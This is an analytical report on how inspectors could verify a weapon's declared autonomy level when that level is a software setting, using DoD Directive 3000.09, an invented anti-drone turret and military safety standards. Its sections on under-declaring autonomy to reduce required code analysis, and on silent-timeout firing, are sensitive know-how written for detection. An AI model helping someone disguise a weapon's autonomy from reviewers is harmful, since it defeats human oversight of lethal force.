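# Verifying the Declared Autonomy Level of Weapons Whose Autonomy Is a Software Setting

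## What a declared autonomy level is and how software settings change it

A weapon's autonomy is how much of the work of finding and attacking a target it does without a person. It ranges from an operator aiming and firing by hand to software that, once someone switches the weapon on, finds targets and fires at them with no further human input. Many weapons in service can operate at more than one level of autonomy, and a software setting, often a mode the crew picks on a console, determines the current level.

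Makers, armed forces and governments nevertheless tend to describe such a weapon by one level, such as "semi-autonomous" or "operator on the loop". This is the weapon's *declared level*. In the United States, it helps determine whether senior officials must approve the weapon, and governments negotiating limits on autonomous weapons need to know which weapons the limits would cover. But the declared level may be inaccurate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, defence contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Even an honest declaration can go out of date, because the setting can be changed in seconds after inspectors leave, with no visible change to the hardware.

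### The steps of an engagement

Military writers call the steps from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. This report divides it into six steps. A sensor *detects* an object. A person or a program *identifies* it, for example as a quadcopter rather than a bird, and then *selects* it as the target. *Approval* is permission to fire on it. The weapon then *fires*. Until the round or missile arrives, it may still be possible to *abort* by ceasing fire, steering a missile away or destroying it in flight.

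A person can take part at any of these steps. An operator might detect targets on a radar screen, or step in only at the end to stop the attack. A claim such as "this weapon is semi-autonomous" should be checked between selection and firing, where a designer can put a *consent check*, a step in the software that withholds fire until an operator has selected or approved the target. An operator who can only abort has less control, because they have to notice a mistake and act on it between the software's choice and the impact. For a gun firing at a nearby drone, that may be a matter of seconds.

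### The American definitions

Engineers have proposed various numerical scales of autonomy, but most policy discussion starts from the three categories defined in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as DoD Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the department has used "Department of War" as a second name since 2025) 90 days to issue an update to the directive, and required a review every year after that. The 90 days ran out in early September, but no published replacement had come to light by early December 2026, so the wording below is that of January 2023. The department may have changed the text without publicity. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the law requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence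 committees of a change within 30 days, and this notice need not be public.

A *semi-autonomous weapon system*, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. But the operator must keep control over which target or group to attack.

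An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is one designed so that the operator can end an engagement, including when the weapon malfunctions, before damage becomes unacceptable.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about a decision "loop". The Congressional Research Service equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human "in the loop", supervised ones with a human "on the loop", and autonomous ones with a human "out of the loop".

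| Step | Semi-autonomous ("in the loop") | Operator-supervised ("on the loop") | Autonomous, unsupervised ("out of the loop") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, identify | Operator or software | Usually software | Usually software |
| Select | Operator | Software | Software |
| Approve | Operator, for each target or for a specific group | Nobody | Nobody |
| Fire | Operator or software | Software | Software |
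| Abort | Depends on the design | Operator can stop the engagement | Depends on the design |

Just Security notes that "in the loop" matches "semi-autonomous" only roughly. "In the loop" suggests that a person consents to every shot, but the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a whole group of targets once and let the software time each shot. The Department of Defense also classes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous. Their crews follow tactics and procedures meant to make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The missile does not check for human consent when it locks on, so the label depends on how the crew behaves, and inspectors could not confirm it by examining the missile's code.

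The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also depends on what someone *intends* the weapon to do, while the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it *can* do. If the software can select targets alone, but the owner means to use it only with an operator's approval, the weapon seems to fit both definitions. Readers of secondary accounts can easily miss this because both the Congressional Research Service and Just Security begin their quotations after the words "is intended to", which makes the category look like a plain fact about the machine. In its rules on senior approval, the Department of Defense groups weapons that have both kinds of mode with autonomous weapons. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". This covers a mode the crew is supposed to use, but it is less clear whether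 it covers a capability that is in the software and that nobody currently plans to switch on.

The capability, marketing and reported use of Anduril's Altius drones each suggest a different autonomy level. According to Just Security, the Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which would put a human in the loop.

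The first version of the directive, as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reported when it came out in 2012, used the term "human operator", while the 2023 text uses "operator". This small change in wording causes some confusion, but the operator is still a human, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

### What counts as a specific target group

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a *specific target group* instead of individual targets. This is a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, to use the Department of Defense's examples. A general class of target does not qualify, nor does a type such as one model of tank. An operator who designates six tanks on a ridge has selected the targets, but if the instruction is to attack any tank of a certain model, the software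 selects them and the weapon is autonomous, even if someone drew up the list of models carefully.

The published definition does not settle how tightly bounded a target group must be or how long an operator's selection of it stays valid. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. The operator did select a specific group, but the software now has to determine whether each tank it finds belonged to that group. A search radius and an expiry time would be natural ways to set the limits in practice, and both would be software settings.

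### How one weapon comes to have several levels

Weapons have had selectable autonomy modes for decades. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, can find, track and fire at targets by itself or wait for a crew member's order to fire. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard radar and missile system, can leave each launch to the crew or launch automatically at threats that match rules the ship's commander has set beforehand. Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode in which the operator must order each launch and an automatic mode in which it launches unless the operator intervenes.

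A mode switch is the most visible way to change a weapon's autonomy level, and probably the easiest to write a rule about. Other changes are harder for the crew to see. Before a mission, staff may load a file that lists the permitted targets and sets the area and hours in which the weapon may fire. Two weapons displaying the same mode can behave very differently under different mission files. A maker can also sell one product at several prices, as carmakers do, by shipping the same software to every customer and unlocking some functions with a licence key. The buyer of the cheaper version then owns a weapon that already contains the code for a higher level of autonomy. A software update can change what every mode and mission file does, sometimes as a side effect of fixing something else.

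An *autonomy setting* is any configurable value that changes what the weapon may do without a human. Examples include the mode, a time limit on the operator's reply, and the rule for what happens when the radio link fails. A *configuration* is one complete combination of software version and settings.

American policy accounts for some of this. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the Department of Defense requires testers to look for new *operating states* when the software changes. An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which would include the active mode. Each new or revised state gets additional testing if the Pentagon's operational test office directs it. A change to the *state transition matrix*, the table of which states the system can move between, may mean repeating operational testing of the whole system. An update that let a weapon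 switch from "ask the operator" to "fire freely" when its link failed would add an entry to the matrix, so it could lead to such retesting.

The definition of an operating state is loose enough that the program's engineers decide which values it includes, and therefore which changes count as a new state. Suppose a mission planner replaces a list of three drone models with "any small aircraft". If the engineers have classed the target list as part of the state, the change creates a new state, which may need testing. If they have classed it as input data, the matrix does not change. A crew that switches between two already tested modes also creates no new state, even though the switch may change the weapon from semi-autonomous to autonomous.

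The White House requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This affects vendors' updates and remotely controlled licences, but has little effect on a unit that changes its own settings.

Target selection can also happen outside the weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies point out that the American definition depends on the human's part in targeting, whatever the system is made of. They argue that software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to a fleet of drones should therefore count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator, and they want the revised directive to cover it. This matters for inspections whether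 or not the Pentagon agrees, because a gun's consent check may correctly wait for an "approved" message while a command program upstream sends that message with no person involved.

### An invented turret with 288 configurations

The example here is made up because details of real weapons' settings are mostly secret. It is a gun turret that protects an airbase against small drones. The operator controls it over a data link from a cabin some distance away. The turret has six settings, which are simpler than a real weapon's would be.

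| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Mode (4) | *Manual*: the operator aims and fires. *Approve each target*: the software finds and tracks targets, and the operator approves each one before the gun fires. *Supervised*: the software selects and fires, and the operator can stop it. *Automatic*: the software selects and fires, and the console has no control for stopping a single engagement. |
| Lost-link behaviour (3) | Hold fire; finish the current engagement and then hold fire; switch to automatic |
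| Approval time limit and its default (3) | No limit; after eight seconds, drop the target; after eight seconds, fire |
| Target list (2) | Three named models of drone; any small aircraft |
| Permitted zone (2) | Above the base; above the base and two kilometres beyond the fence |
| Software build (2) | Build 1; build 2, with revised target recognition |

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 288 configurations. Some behave alike because, for example, the approval time limit does nothing in supervised mode, but an inspector would need to know the software well to be sure of that. If the crew could set the time limit to any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, with either default, that setting would have 121 values instead of 3, and the turret would have 11,616 configurations.

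Suppose that the maker declares the turret semi-autonomous and demonstrates it in the mode called "approve each target". A quarter of the configurations, 72, have that mode. In 24 of them, the turret switches to automatic when the link fails. Another 16 handle a lost link safely but fire if the operator has not answered within eight seconds, and an operator's silence is hard to describe as a selection. In the remaining 32, the settings don't allow the gun to fire at a target that nobody approved. Manual mode adds 48 more, because only the lost-link setting can conflict with the declaration in that mode. In all, 80 of the 288 configurations fit the declaration, assuming that the software does what its settings specify.

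Loading the target list does not count as an operator selecting a specific target group in any of the other cases, because even the narrow list names drone models, which are types of target.

### Words for checking

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification meets the real need. A turret that fires when the eight seconds run out passes verification if its specification calls for that, but only validation would check whether eight seconds gives an operator a genuine choice.

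*Testing* means running the system, or a simulation of it, and observing what happens. It gives direct evidence only about the configurations and conditions tested, so any conclusion about others needs an argument. An *audit* is an examination of records and practices by people independent of those who produced them. For example, an auditor might compare the turret's logs with the orders that authorised each change of mode.

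An *assurance case* is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. For the turret, the property might be "fires only at targets an operator has approved", and the use might be the defence of this airbase. The argument would have to show that the software behaves as specified in the 80 suitable configurations. It would also have to show what prevents a crew, a mission planner or an update from switching the turret to one of the other 208.

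## Whether an autonomy level can be measured

If the turret's maker calls it semi-autonomous, an inspector first has to find out what the maker means. The label can stand for at least five different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| What "semi-autonomous" may mean | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| *Intention*: the designers meant the turret to fire only at targets that an operator selects | Requirements, design reviews, contracts, training manuals |
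| *Capability*: the installed software cannot fire at an unselected target under any setting | The program itself and a full list of its settings, including locked ones |
| *Present settings*: the turret cannot fire at an unselected target as it is now set up | A reliable reading of the software version and every setting, and knowledge of what each one does |
| *Practice*: operators really do choose the targets | Logs, recordings, interviews, experiments with crews |
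| *Permission*: the rules forbid the crew to use the turret in any other way | Orders and rules of engagement, which are often classified |

The five statements can easily disagree. Suppose the turret's designers wanted an operator to approve every target, and today's settings require it, but the software still contains an automatic mode that standing orders let the crew use at night. Suppose also that the operators approve every request within a second, without looking at the picture. The turret would then be semi-autonomous by intention and by present settings, but not by capability or permission, and it would be doubtful whether it was semi-autonomous in practice.

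It is also easy to offer evidence for one statement as if it supported another. An order forbidding automatic mode doesn't stop the software from entering that mode when the data link fails. A year of logs in which operators approved every shot shows how the crew worked, but the turret may have settings that nobody used that year.

The American definitions already mix intention with capability, and some readers add permission. Just Security treats a weapon as fully autonomous if it is "able and authorized" to select and engage targets without a person. The Department of Defense's definition does not include the word "authorized". If it did, a commander could move a weapon from one category to another by signing an order, and an inspector examining the weapon would find no change.

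Practice is the hardest of the five to measure, because an operator can press the approval button without deciding anything. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American statement to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, in which the delegation said that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends "would be exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation added that automation can itself put human judgment into effect. On that view, the people who designed and tested the weapon exercised some of the judgment in advance, so even a complete record of the operator's button presses would be only part of the evidence.

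### Three scales

Engineers have tried for decades to replace such labels with a scale. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the form in which people usually cite it today, the scale has ten levels:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
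3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
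10. The computer decides and acts without reference to the person.

For a weapon, the important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, where the system stops needing the operator's approval to act and instead acts unless the operator objects. The other levels are less useful for checking a declaration, because levels 2 to 4 differ in how much advice the operator gets and levels 7 to 9 in how much the operator is told afterwards. The scale also gives one number to a whole task. Later researchers divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own degree of automation.

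A single number is not enough to describe a weapon's autonomy. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish four functions of a weapon: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. Many precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, but a person chooses the target. By their account, the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets automatically with motion detectors, but its other functions are not autonomous. Counting automated functions would rank the munition as more autonomous than the sentry gun, even though a person does the munition's targeting.

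A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made a more elaborate attempt. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes three separate axes: the system's independence from humans, the complexity of its mission, and the complexity of its environment. The paper's example is a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle but which few people would call highly autonomous. Evaluators break a mission into small tasks, score each task on a list of metrics, and average the scores to get a value for each axis.

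The group considered combining the three axes into one index but judged that this would probably oversimplify. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 have the same total as 2, 5 and 8, but they describe very different machines. Averaging can also hide a large change within one axis. If ten equally weighted metrics all stand at 5 and an engineer removes the consent check, raising one metric to 10, the average rises only to 5.5.

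One ALFUS metric is the share of time that a person spends interacting with the system. The group's reference table lists an interaction time of 36 to 65 percent for systems in which the "human approves decisions". Suppose the turret takes 30 seconds to deal with a drone, and the operator spends three of those seconds approving the shot. The interaction time is then 10 percent, which falls in a more autonomous band, where the machine only informs people and they set strategic goals. The metric measures how busy the operator is, so it misses the fact that the gun cannot fire without the operator's brief approval.

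ALFUS also excludes missiles, rockets and artillery from its definition of an unmanned system. Huang and colleagues left open how to treat a level that changes during a mission, as it normally does in a weapon with a mode switch.

The scale with the most practical influence is the one for cars. SAE International (2021), an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, it does all the driving, but the user must take over on request. A Level 4 system does not need anyone to take over, but it works only within limits such as certain roads or weather. Level 5 has no such limits. The maker assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively verify that level.

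Bad performance does not automatically change a car's SAE level. If the user of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car remains at Level 3 and the user is still responsible for taking over. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, in the edition published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, explains that a person's "role" is the one the design expects, whatever the person actually does. Outsiders therefore depend on the manufacturer to determine a feature's level. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* sets out a method for sorting features into the SAE levels, but an evaluator needs the manufacturer's description of each feature's proper use to apply it correctly.

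Defining an autonomy level by design intent suits weapons inspection badly, though it probably works well enough for cars, where drivers mainly use the level to know what they have to do. If inspectors saw the turret fire at a drone that nobody had approved as a target, the maker could call this a defect in a semi-autonomous weapon. That answer would be hard to refute, because the level depends on what the designers intended.

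Two of SAE International's other rules would transfer well to weapons. One car can have several features at different levels, so the standard distinguishes a vehicle *equipped* with a feature from one in which the feature is *engaged*. An accurate description must also include the conditions for which the maker designed the feature. A declaration about the turret could likewise list every installed mode, the mode in use, and that mode's targets and zone.

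### The case against levels, and the reply

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Department of Defense abandon autonomy levels. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them unhelpful to designers and even counterproductive.

The task force reasoned that levels draw attention to the computer, although results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission. But a mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and people and software may divide each one differently from minute to minute. A system can therefore be at more than one level at the same time. The task force also thought that many planners had misread Sheridan. He had offered a vocabulary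 for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given moment, and the planners had treated it as a series of development goals, each harder to reach than the last.

The Defense Science Board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers state which functions belong to the human and which to the computer, and how this division changes with the phase of the mission and the rank of the user. This record would be more useful to an inspector than a number because it would show whether the human or the computer selects the target in each phase.

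In a reply to a commentary by Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree with him that existing models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. If so, even a correctly assigned level is weak evidence of how operators will use a weapon.

The reply is that law and procurement need categories. Officials have to know whether they must review a weapon before its development and whether a treaty covers it. The Department of Defense adopted its own categories only months after the Defense Science Board's advice. American car regulators also adopted categories in 2016. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers were to determine their own SAE level, and the regulator would review it and tell them if it disagreed.

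A rule with poorly defined categories can end up restricting nothing. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that China publicly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but they consider China's criteria technologically and logically implausible. They also find that there is still no universally accepted definition, standard or benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

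In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn want lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is, instead of whether it is autonomous, and want a framework for answering that question. A scale would describe weapons better than a yes-or-no label, but an approval rule would still need a cut-off.

Engineers also still use autonomy levels. In *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025), a paper sponsored by the Air Force Research Laboratory, Baker, Wojcik and Phillips build on levels they defined in earlier work. They now want designers to put autonomous elements into every subsystem and component, which would make a single number for the whole spacecraft harder to interpret.

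The Defense Science Board's argument is convincing as advice to designers, which is how the task force meant it. The task force wanted to help the department make more use of autonomy and was not considering how to check a declaration. An inspector can accept the argument and still ask about one function, whether the weapon can fire at something that no operator selected.

### A claim that is either true or false

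Unlike a level, that question has a yes-or-no answer, and it can be stated exactly. Let *c* be a configuration, and let *R(c)* be the set of its *reachable* operating states, meaning every state that the system can get into after start-up while its settings stay the same. For a state *s* and a target *x*, let *F(s, x)* mean that the software permits fire at *x*. Let *O(s, x)* mean that an operator has selected *x*, individually or as part of a specific target group, and that the selection is still valid. Then *c* is semi-autonomous if:

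**for every state *s* in *R(c)* and every target *x*, if *F(s, x)* is true, then *O(s, x)* is true.**

The claim is that the weapon cannot, in any reachable state, fire at a target that no operator selected. One counterexample refutes this claim, but confirming it requires ruling out counterexamples in every reachable state, including those that follow a lost link, a failed sensor or the arrival of many drones at once. Testers can estimate the autonomy level from the behaviour they observe, but they see only some of these states, so confirmation usually requires some form of mathematical proof.

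The claim can cover only the *present settings* or *every setting that can be loaded*. To verify the narrow claim, the inspector needs to check only the current configuration. The broad claim is true only if the condition holds for every configuration in *L*, the set of configurations that someone could load. With the turret set to "approve each target", no time limit and "hold fire" on a lost link, the narrow claim is true, but the broad claim is false because only 80 of the 288 configurations meet the condition.

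A maker could make the broad claim true by removing options. If it deletes the supervised and automatic modes, the lost-link option that switches to automatic, and the time limit that ends in firing, there remain two modes, two lost-link options, two time limits, two target lists, two zones and two software builds. That leaves 64 configurations, all of which meet the condition. The customer loses 16 harmless manual configurations, but the claim holds whichever remaining settings the crew chooses.

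The contents of *L* depend on who might change the weapon. A crew may be able to change the mode, while a depot can also change the lost-link behaviour and the maker can install a new program. Since a new program could do anything, examining today's software cannot support a claim about every future version. That claim has to rest on control over who can install software.

The result also depends on whether the analyst treats the mode as a fixed setting or as part of the operating state. If the crew can change modes during a mission, it is reasonable to treat the mode as part of the state. *R(c)* then includes the states that follow a switch to automatic, and the turret fails even the narrow claim. If the analyst treats the mode as fixed, the same turret passes. Whoever declares an autonomy level should therefore list the settings they assume nobody will change.

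In *O(s, x)*, the target *x* has to be a physical object, but software works with *tracks*, its running estimates of where each object is. If an operator approves a shot at one drone and that drone's path then crosses another's, the software may attach the approval to the wrong drone. Its internal record would then show a properly approved shot at a drone that nobody chose. The condition also does not cover the quality of the decision, so an operator who approves every shot without looking satisfies it as fully as one who studies each picture.

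### Why the settings do not form a ladder

The turret's autonomy level can't be read from its mode switch, even if the modes are ranked from manual to automatic, because the level also depends on the approval time limit. Suppose the turret is in "approve each target" mode with the eight-second limit that defaults to fire, and the software asks for approval of a drone. If the operator says no, the turret drops the target. If the operator doesn't answer in time, the software permits fire. The software can therefore permit fire on a target that no operator has selected, which makes the configuration autonomous in effect.

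Changing the turret's default from "drop the target" to "fire" moves it from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, while the console still displays "approve each target". The turret then follows the same logic as Patriot's automatic mode.

A base commander may want this setting because a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 240 metres in eight seconds, and because the base's defence would otherwise depend on one person who could be injured or distracted. But the software cannot distinguish an attentive operator who stays silent, and so arguably consents, from one who is absent or whose screen has frozen. The commander did not select the targets in advance by choosing the default either, because that choice applies to any drones that arrive later.

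How much the operator decides depends on the size of the attack. Suppose six drones appear together, the software sends six requests at once, and the operator needs five seconds to judge each. The operator answers the first request after five seconds and would answer the second after ten. At eight seconds, the turret gets permission to fire at the five drones whose requests are still unanswered. A demonstration with one drone would have shown an operator in full control, because the operator would have answered the only request in time.

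Lost-link behaviour breaks the ladder in another way. Compare two configurations:

- *A*: "approve each target" with no time limit, switching to automatic if the link fails.
- *B*: "supervised", holding fire if the link fails.

Suppose two weapons, *A* and *B*, each have a communications link to a human operator. *A* fires only at approved targets while the link works, but selects its own if the link fails. *B* selects its own targets while the link works and stops firing if it fails. Neither is more autonomous in every situation, so the two have no general ranking. Mathematicians call this a *partial order*, in which only some pairs can be ranked. Judging which weapon gives people more control would require knowing how often the link fails, which an enemy can influence by jamming it.

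### When a target group scatters

For the turret, it is usually clear whether an operator selected the target. When an operator selects a group, *O(s, x)* itself can be vague. For example, the drone swarm reaches the tank formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance found it, and by then the tanks have scattered.

Suppose that the formation had six tanks and that they can cross open country at 30 kilometres per hour. After 20 minutes, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Suppose also that four tanks of the same model, from another unit, are in that area. The swarm's software needs a rule for deciding which tanks the operator selected, and there are at least three candidates:

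- *Continuous tracking*: a tank counts only if a sensor has followed it without a break since the operator selected the group. This fits the idea of selection best, but the swarm may have nothing to attack if the sensor lost sight of the tanks.
- *Area and time*: any tank of that model counts if it is inside a set circle before a set deadline. Software can apply this rule exactly. With a 10-kilometre circle, however, it would accept all ten tanks, including the four that nobody selected. A two-kilometre circle would probably exclude most of those four, along with any selected tank that had driven further.
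- *Model alone*: any tank of that model counts. This is a type of target, not a specific group.

As the circle grows and the deadline gets later, the area-and-time rule becomes more like the rule based on model alone. There is no obvious distance or time limit beyond which the operator is no longer selecting the targets. Just Security notes that the Department of Defense's examples repeat the word "particular", which suggests fairly narrow groups. In its view, hunting for the scattered tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the swarm stayed inside its assigned area. It would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack could be held responsible for an unlawful strike.

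An inspector can work around some of this vagueness by checking the claim against both the strictest and the loosest reasonable rules. On any reasonable reading, a weapon that passes under the strictest rule is semi-autonomous, and one that fails under the loosest is autonomous. The turret that fires after eight seconds of silence fails both, since nobody selected a target. A swarm that uses the area-and-time rule may fail under the strictest rule and pass under the loosest. Engineers could show that its drones never attack outside the circle or after the deadline, but someone with authority over the definition would still have to decide whether every tank inside the circle counts as selected.

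## What safety standards require when authority is a setting

The turret's maker will have a large file of design records, such as requirements, hazard analyses, design review minutes and test reports. These are good evidence of what its engineers intended. They also show what the software can do, if someone examined the program closely enough. The safety standard the maker worked to determines how closely it had to examine the program.

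The two most relevant standards are MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general standard for system safety, and DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft. DoD Directive 3000.09 requires weapon programs to follow MIL-STD-882E, while DO-178C has more detailed rules about software that people can reconfigure. Both are meant to prevent accidents, but a shot fired without an operator's consent may not count as one. If a turret destroys a hostile drone that nobody approved as a target and no one gets hurt, a conventional hazard analysis may have no entry for the event. An inspector should therefore check whether the analysis lists a hazard such as "fires at a target that no operator selected" that applies regardless of what the shot hits.

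### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

Safety engineers usually rate a risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. But they can rarely estimate how often a specialised program will fail, so the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) replaces probability, for software, with how much control the software has over dangerous hardware.

The engineers start from a hazard and rate its severity. A hazard is *catastrophic* if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. It is *critical* if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. The two lower ratings are *marginal* and *negligible*. A gun that fires at the wrong object can kill, so the hazard in the turret's fire command is catastrophic.

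The engineers then put each software function in one of five *software control categories*. The category and the severity together give a *software criticality index*, from 1 for the most critical software to 5 for software with no effect on safety.

| Control category | What the software does | Example from the turret | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way to detect a problem and step in safely | Fire command in automatic mode | 1 | 1 |
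| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in | Fire command in supervised mode, if there is time to stop a wrong shot | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with several independent safeguards against each hazard | Fire command in "approve each target" mode, if separate interlocks back up the consent check | 2 | 3 |
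| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Barrel-temperature display, if a separate cut-out stops an overheated gun | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor gives safety information | Record of operators' training hours | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the *level of rigour*, the minimum work that the program must do. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may skip analysing the code, and at index 3 the design as well. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

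MIL-STD-882E and the directive use "semi-autonomous" differently, which can mislead a reader who knows the directive. In MIL-STD-882E, the term describes software that acts by itself but leaves time for a safeguard to intervene. Under the directive, a weapon that works this way would be an operator-supervised *autonomous* weapon. A hazard analysis that lists the fire command as "semi-autonomous" therefore does not support a declaration that the weapon is semi-autonomous, and may contradict it.

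Category 3 is closer to the directive's idea of a semi-autonomous weapon, but it does not prove human consent either. It covers commands that a "control entity" has to complete, and that wording seems to include a second computer.

### Whether a lower declaration saves work

The maker could present the same turret as "supervised" or as "approve each target". Calling it "supervised" puts the fire command in category 2 with index 1, so engineers must analyse the code. Declaring the lower autonomy level, "approve each target", puts the command in category 3 with index 2, so they may skip the code analysis, which is one of the five tasks. Describing an automatic turret as supervised would not remove any tasks, since both descriptions lead to index 1.

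Declaring a lower autonomy level avoids more analysis when the worst possible accident is less severe. If the turret fired nets instead of bullets, its worst accident might be rated critical. The fire command would then have index 1 in automatic mode and index 3 in "approve each target" mode, so declaring the lower level would avoid analysis of the design and the code.

A maker that actually meets the requirements for category 3 probably spends more than it saves. The category requires redundant, independent safeguards against each hazard, and a consent check that runs on the same processor as the targeting software is hardly independent of it. The turret might need a separate circuit that cuts power to the trigger until the operator presses a button. A maker saves money by under-declaring only if nobody checks for such safeguards. Under-declaring also avoids the analysis best suited to finding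 a path through the program that leads to firing without approval.

The directive gives makers a larger incentive than the safety standard does to declare a weapon semi-autonomous, because it exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons from senior approval. The Department of Defense wants programs to document any claim to this exemption before formal development and again before fielding. An inspector could compare that document with the hazard analysis. If the maker claimed the exemption but put the fire command in category 1, someone should have to explain the discrepancy.

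A program may leave required tasks undone if it records the resulting risk, which counts as "high" for index 1 and "serious" for index 2. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. Index 1 in the records therefore does not show that anyone analysed the code, so an inspector needs either the results of the analysis or the signed acceptance of the risk of omitting it.

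MIL-STD-882E better addresses whether an order can substitute for a technical barrier. It ranks remedies from best to worst: choose a design that eliminates the hazard, alter the design to reduce the risk, add engineered safeguards, add warnings, and rely on procedures and training. It does not allow a program to record a hazard as "eliminated" because of doctrine, training or warnings. Programs should also avoid relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. A standing order against using automatic mode would therefore be a poor basis for declaring the turret semi-autonomous, whereas deleting the mode would eliminate the hazard.

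The operator is an imperfect safeguard too. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a set of rules for staff at a US Air Force test centre, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. At those rates, an operator who handled 1,000 approval requests would make between 1 and 100 errors. The centre therefore does not let a hazard analysis use human action to lower the probability of an accident below level C, which MIL-STD-882E defines as "occasional". Under that standard, a catastrophic accident with level C probability is a high risk. The centre's rules do not govern weapons in general, but they suggest why an approval button alone should not earn the turret a lenient rating.

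The right category can also change without any change to the turret. MIL-STD-882E recommends reassessing the category of older software when it becomes part of a larger system. If an army connects the turret to a command program that sends approvals automatically, any earlier analysis by the maker would still describe the old arrangement.

The 2012 standard remains in use with one set of amendments. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes these amendments, called Change 1, which the Pentagon issued on 27 September 2023. Change 1 mainly added civilian harm to what safety engineers must consider, and Hales lists no change to the software tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if the group recommended it and a higher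 council approved. The Air Force test centre was still working from 882E with Change 1 in May 2026, and no published 882F had been found by early December.

### A mode that is installed but switched off

DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E according to how bad a failure could be, with Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. It has no equivalent of the control categories, so a maker cannot lower the level just by describing the software as less autonomous, although a design with independent backups can justify a lower level for some components. The directive does not require DO-178C for weapons, but the standard is still a useful model because aircraft makers have long sold one program in several configurations.

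The standard handles configurable software under four headings, which can overlap:

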